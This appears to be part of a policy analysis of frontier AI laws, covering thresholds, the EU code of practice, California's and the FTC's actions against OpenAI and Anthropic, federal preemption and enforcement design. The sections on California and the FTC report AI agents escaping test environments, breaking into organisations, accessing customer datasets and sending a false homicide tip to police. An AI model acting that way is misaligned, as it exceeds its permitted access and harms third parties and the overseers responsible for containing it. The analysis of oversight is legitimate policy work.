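|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed-model company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | All duties | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and a free trial product | 2 × 10^26 | None | Lighter duties, no civil penalty | No | Yes, if Europeans can use the product |
| Foreign developer that publishes its model's weights | 6 × 10^25 | $900 million | None | No | Yes |
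| Company that adapts another developer's model | 5 × 10^24, on a model that took 3 × 10^26 | $700 million | None | No | Probably not |
| Company that uses its strongest model only internally | 4 × 10^26 | $2 billion | All duties, but no transparency report until release | Yes | Possibly not |

The laboratory with no revenue escapes most of the American duties because investors' money does not count as revenue. A real example of such a company is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product. The test is also based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so if the hypothetical laboratory started charging in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would still count as a small developer until January 2028. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, uses spending instead of revenue. According to CSIS,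 it would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million across its models over 12 months, which would almost certainly include this laboratory.

The foreign developer falls below the American computing line, but its model may still be dangerous. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less computing. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers posed a catastrophic risk, but lawmakers dropped the provision. The European Commission can itself designate a model below 10^25 operations, which is much faster than going through a legislature. This power is also easier to abuse, so the Commission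 should publish its reasons each time and apply them to every similar model.

Even when a law covers a foreign developer, officials may struggle to enforce it. California could fine a company with no staff, customers or assets in the United States and never collect the money. The AI Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative within it, which at least gives officials someone to contact.

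SB 53 doesn't cover the adapting company because it counts only developers that used more than 10^26 operations themselves. CSIS notes that the EU places light transparency duties on companies that retrain a model. But under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of an adapted model only if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. In this example, that threshold would be 10^26 operations, 20 times what the company used. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing. A better trigger would be a change in what the model can do or refuses to do, as in the invented testing commitment's definition of a major update.

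A model used for purely internal processes can be exempt from the AI Act if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that used its strongest model to design the next one might claim this exemption, but probably couldn't if the same model also ran customer support for Europeans. The American laws are better suited to internal use because they depend on a model's training rather than its release.

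These tests also require facts that only developers have. Citing the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for the law, so outside estimates had probably missed at least one developer. A regulator that relied on these estimates could pursue companies that publish their computing figures and overlook those that keep them secret. Regulators should require every developer near the threshold to report the total computation used in training each year, with auditable records.

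### Full, partial and missing signatures in Europe

European law covers most of the leading developers, but they have not all made the same commitments. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "over-reach" and said other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

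Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave the company's reasons in July 2025. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also predicted that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them.

The objection about scope has some basis, because the act, unlike the code, does not explicitly require outside evaluation of models. According to CSIS, industry argued that the code therefore went beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". A company can reasonably decline to make a voluntary promise that goes beyond the law. The objection about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what the Commission will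 accept.

xAI made the same promises about severe risks as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Commission has no reason to supervise its safety work differently. Its partial signature matters only for transparency and copyright, where it has to show compliance in some other way. Meta has to do this for safety, transparency and copyright.

To treat them all alike, the Commission should judge each company against the act and use the code only as evidence. It could send every provider the same questions about a model:

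- Which version did you test, and for which dangers?
- Who ran the tests, for how long, and with which safeguards on?
- How many attempts did they make, and what were the results?
- What did you change because of the results?

Suppose a signatory gave its outside assessor eight days and tested 15 novices. Another company refused to sign and used only its own staff, but gave them six weeks, tested 200 novices and kept complete records. The Commission might find that the signatory's evaluation was inadequate and that the other company had complied. If it passed the signatory for signing, or failed the other company for refusing, it would be judging them by whether they signed rather than by how well they evaluated their models.

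The Commission can fairly send more requests for information to companies that don't sign the code, as long as the extra questions fill real gaps. It should end up with the same amount of evidence about each company. The act also tells the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A lower fine makes sense for a signatory that kept its promises and opened its records, since that made the breach easier to find. Signing alone shouldn't reduce a fine, or companies would sign just to get the reduction.

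### OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out

OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that California's November lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. Anthropic, at least, has reported similar events. Its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

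Some companies may handle a common problem worse than others. California's case concerns both how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests and what it told the public. According to Xinhua, the intrusion at the center of the case lasted about two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customer datasets. To show that it was singled out, OpenAI would have to name a rival that caused similar harm and misled the public in a similar way, which its published statement did not do.

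In the autumn, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, told TheWrap that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic. His office had acted against xAI in January over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records. That letter shows that Bonta has pursued companies other than OpenAI, but it is little evidence of how he treats escaped agents.

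Bonta has good reason to start with the gravest incident. A complex suit can occupy a public office for years, so he may not have the staff to bring several at once. The attack on Hugging Face has a known victim and published technical reports, which make it easier to prove. Other developers would also learn from a ruling what the law requires of their own tests. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958). A maker of car parts asked to delay an order against its pricing until its competitors faced the same order. The court let the commission decide whether to delay, unless the commission clearly abused its discretion. The ruling concerned a federal agency, so it does not decide California's case.

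This argument weakens over time. If Bonta won against OpenAI and then ignored equally serious conduct at Anthropic or Google, OpenAI would have borne a burden that its rivals escaped. The table lists evidence that would support a claim of selective enforcement, and what an investigator should check before accepting the claim.

| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| The state demanded records from OpenAI but not from a rival with similar incidents | Whether the rival had already supplied them |
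| A rival's records show similar harm and similar false statements, but the state takes no action | Whether the state is still preparing a case, or lacks proof |
| Officials' messages show that they chose OpenAI for publicity or political advantage | Whether the people who wrote them made the decision |

Lawsuit counts are much weaker evidence of unequal treatment. If a state brought three suits and chose among six developers at random each time, all three would be against the same company about 3% of the time (1/6 × 1/6). But if one developer ran half of all agents, and each developer's chance of being sued were proportional to the number of agents it ran, all three suits would be against that developer 12.5% of the time. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Those cases concern different conduct, and OpenAI's large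 consumer business gives it more chances to harm consumers.

Bonta also agreed, when speaking to TheWrap, that action by his office could encourage legislation. OpenAI could cite this as evidence of a political purpose. But most public enforcement influences lawmakers, so the remark would matter only if there were also evidence that he had chosen not to act against a comparable rival.

### The Federal Trade Commission's wider inquiry

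The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In summer 2026 it opened an investigation of several AI companies at once, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and it confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

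About two weeks later, the FTC sent its first legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic only. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that other organisations would receive theirs later. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Engadget reports that it also wants some of the companies' marketing material. With the same kinds of documents from both companies, officials can compare the incidents and check whether each company's advertising matched its records.

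This inquiry is better compared with Bonta's investigation than with his lawsuit, because he too was looking at more than one company before he sued. If the FTC finds that only one developer deceived the public, it should also sue only that one. A broad inquiry makes the choice of defendant easier to justify, but it takes longer, and an agency could treat every company equally by taking no action against any of them.

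The FTC's independence is another concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which in Engadget's view was aimed more at keeping American companies in the lead than at regulation. Somebody who promotes an industry may find it hard to punish its most successful companies. If the FTC published its questions and its reasons for closing any case, outsiders could judge whether it had treated those companies leniently.

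### One incident, several regulators

A company that operates in several jurisdictions may have to report the same incident to a regulator in each one, with different deadlines and definitions. Filing these reports costs the largest developers very little money, but it takes up the time of the engineers who are trying to contain the problem. The regulators may also receive accounts that don't match because the company wrote them on different days.

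A shared form would remove most of the duplication. It could begin with the facts all regulators need, such as the model, the time of discovery, the people affected and the steps taken to contain the harm. Each regulator would add only the questions its law requires. The company would send the form to all of them by the earliest deadline and make any corrections in one place. Each regulator would still decide whether the company had broken the law it enforces.

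Regulators can go further and accept compliance with another set of rules in place of their own. SB 53 allows a limited version of this. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then choose to follow that rule instead. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. The provision does not cover reports made to New York or EU regulators.

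States can more safely accept facts from each other's audits than judgements. California could safely accept an Illinois auditor's finding that an assessor had 8 days of access. It should be more careful about accepting the auditor's opinion that the developer "substantially complied", because the auditor applied a different law and the developer chose the auditor. If every state had to accept such opinions, developers would look for the most lenient auditor in any state.

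### One national rule or many state rules

Congress could remove the differences between states by overriding their AI laws, known as preemption, but it had not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The main attempts since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). President Trump signed the order in December 2025, and it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

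Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to a July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the federal government could order restrictions on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a suit like Bonta's could probably still go ahead.

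Trahan changed course after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of the next Congress. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The bill still needs Republican support, because Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a presidential veto.

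With a federal floor, courts would sometimes find it hard to tell whether a state law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required a report within 72 hours, but only if someone was hurt, and a state law allowed 15 days but also covered escapes that hurt nobody. The state law would be more protective for harmless escapes and less protective for injuries. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the state's duty to report harmless escapes, or compare them as a whole and perhaps strike down the state law. Congress should specify which method courts should use.

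Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued for a national standard at a debate reported on 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting rules would burden small businesses most. The CCIA has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025, so it is of almost no use for judging the cost of three similar frontier safety laws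 that exempt small businesses from their main duties.

A stronger argument for a national rule is that a dangerous model threatens people in every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted this at the same debate, saying that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over subjects such as fraud and children's safety. But he opposed a three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In February the White House had told Utah's senate leader that Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill later died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

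Supporters of state action also argue that Congress has been slow. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties urged it in November 2025 to let states use existing laws and develop new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said at the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. States can also learn from each other, as Illinois did when it added mandatory audits to rules much like California's.

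Whether a single federal regulator would treat companies more equally than the states would depends mostly on the quality of that regulator. One capable agency would apply one definition to every developer, which three attorneys general could not guarantee. But if that agency were short of staff, or reluctant to act against a politically favoured company, no state could step in. Letting both federal and state officials enforce a federal minimum would reduce this danger. It would also bring back some inconsistency, which the officials could limit by sharing evidence and agreeing on who leads each case. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* adds that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, so replacing state laws with a federal one could also deprive regulators of a source of evidence.

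### Tools for even-handed enforcement

Published penalty criteria should let a company estimate what a breach will cost before it commits one. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, publishes a five-step method. It takes away what the firm gained, adds a penalty for seriousness, and then adjusts for the firm's conduct, for deterrence and for early settlement.

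An AI regulator could announce that it will fine a company five times its estimated gain from a deliberate breach, or 1.2 times if the company reports the breach before it knows of an investigation. The table applies these fines to the two companies from the start of this section.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $200 million | $10 million |
| Standard fine | $1 billion | $50 million |
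| Expected fine if it stays silent (30% chance) | $300 million | $15 million |
| Fine if it reports itself | $240 million | $12 million |

The regulator has treated the companies equally, even though one fine is 20 times the other. Each company does best by running the test, and a company that has skipped it does better to confess than to stay silent. Estimates of the gain from skipping the test will be rough, so the regulator should publish how it reached them. Legislators would also have to raise the maximum penalties, since the American laws cap them at a few million dollars per violation and the European maximum would be too low for the smaller company.

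The regulator should send every covered developer the same questions on the same day. It might ask how often a model escaped its test environment in the past year, how long staff took to notice, whom the escapes affected and what the company told the public. The request should define each term and ask for the total number of tasks, so that the regulator can decide which company to investigate first by the rate of escapes rather than the count. A developer with 20 escapes in 2 million tasks has five times the rate of one with 80 escapes in 40 million.

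The regulator would keep a public record of its decisions, listing for each case the duty involved, the main facts, its response and the criteria it applied. A company's lawyers could then look up how the regulator had treated another company and argue that their client should get the same treatment. The regulator would remove hazardous details and trade secrets, as it does for safety documents. The record should also include informal advice and warnings, because favouritism is easiest to hide in these milder responses.

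A regulator can treat companies as unequally by declining to act as by issuing fines, and outsiders usually never hear about the cases it declines. The FTC sometimes publishes a letter explaining why it has closed an investigation. An AI regulator could do this for every case it formally opens and then drops, saying whether it found no breach, lacked evidence or had more urgent work. Publicity can harm a company that did nothing wrong, so the regulator could leave out the company's name if the investigation was not already public. If the reason was more urgent work, the regulator should have to reopen the case or give another reason after a year.

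With only a handful of frontier developers, there will be too few cases to detect bias statistically, so someone has to read the files. Every two years, a state auditor or a panel of retired judges could take a set of cases, including those the regulator dropped, and remove the companies' names. Reviewers would apply the published criteria and propose a response to each case before seeing what the regulator had done. Some might still recognise a famous incident, so the set should include many minor ones. If the reviewers' proposals were consistently harsher than the regulator's decisions for one company and milder for another, the regulator would have to explain the difference publicly or change how it decides.
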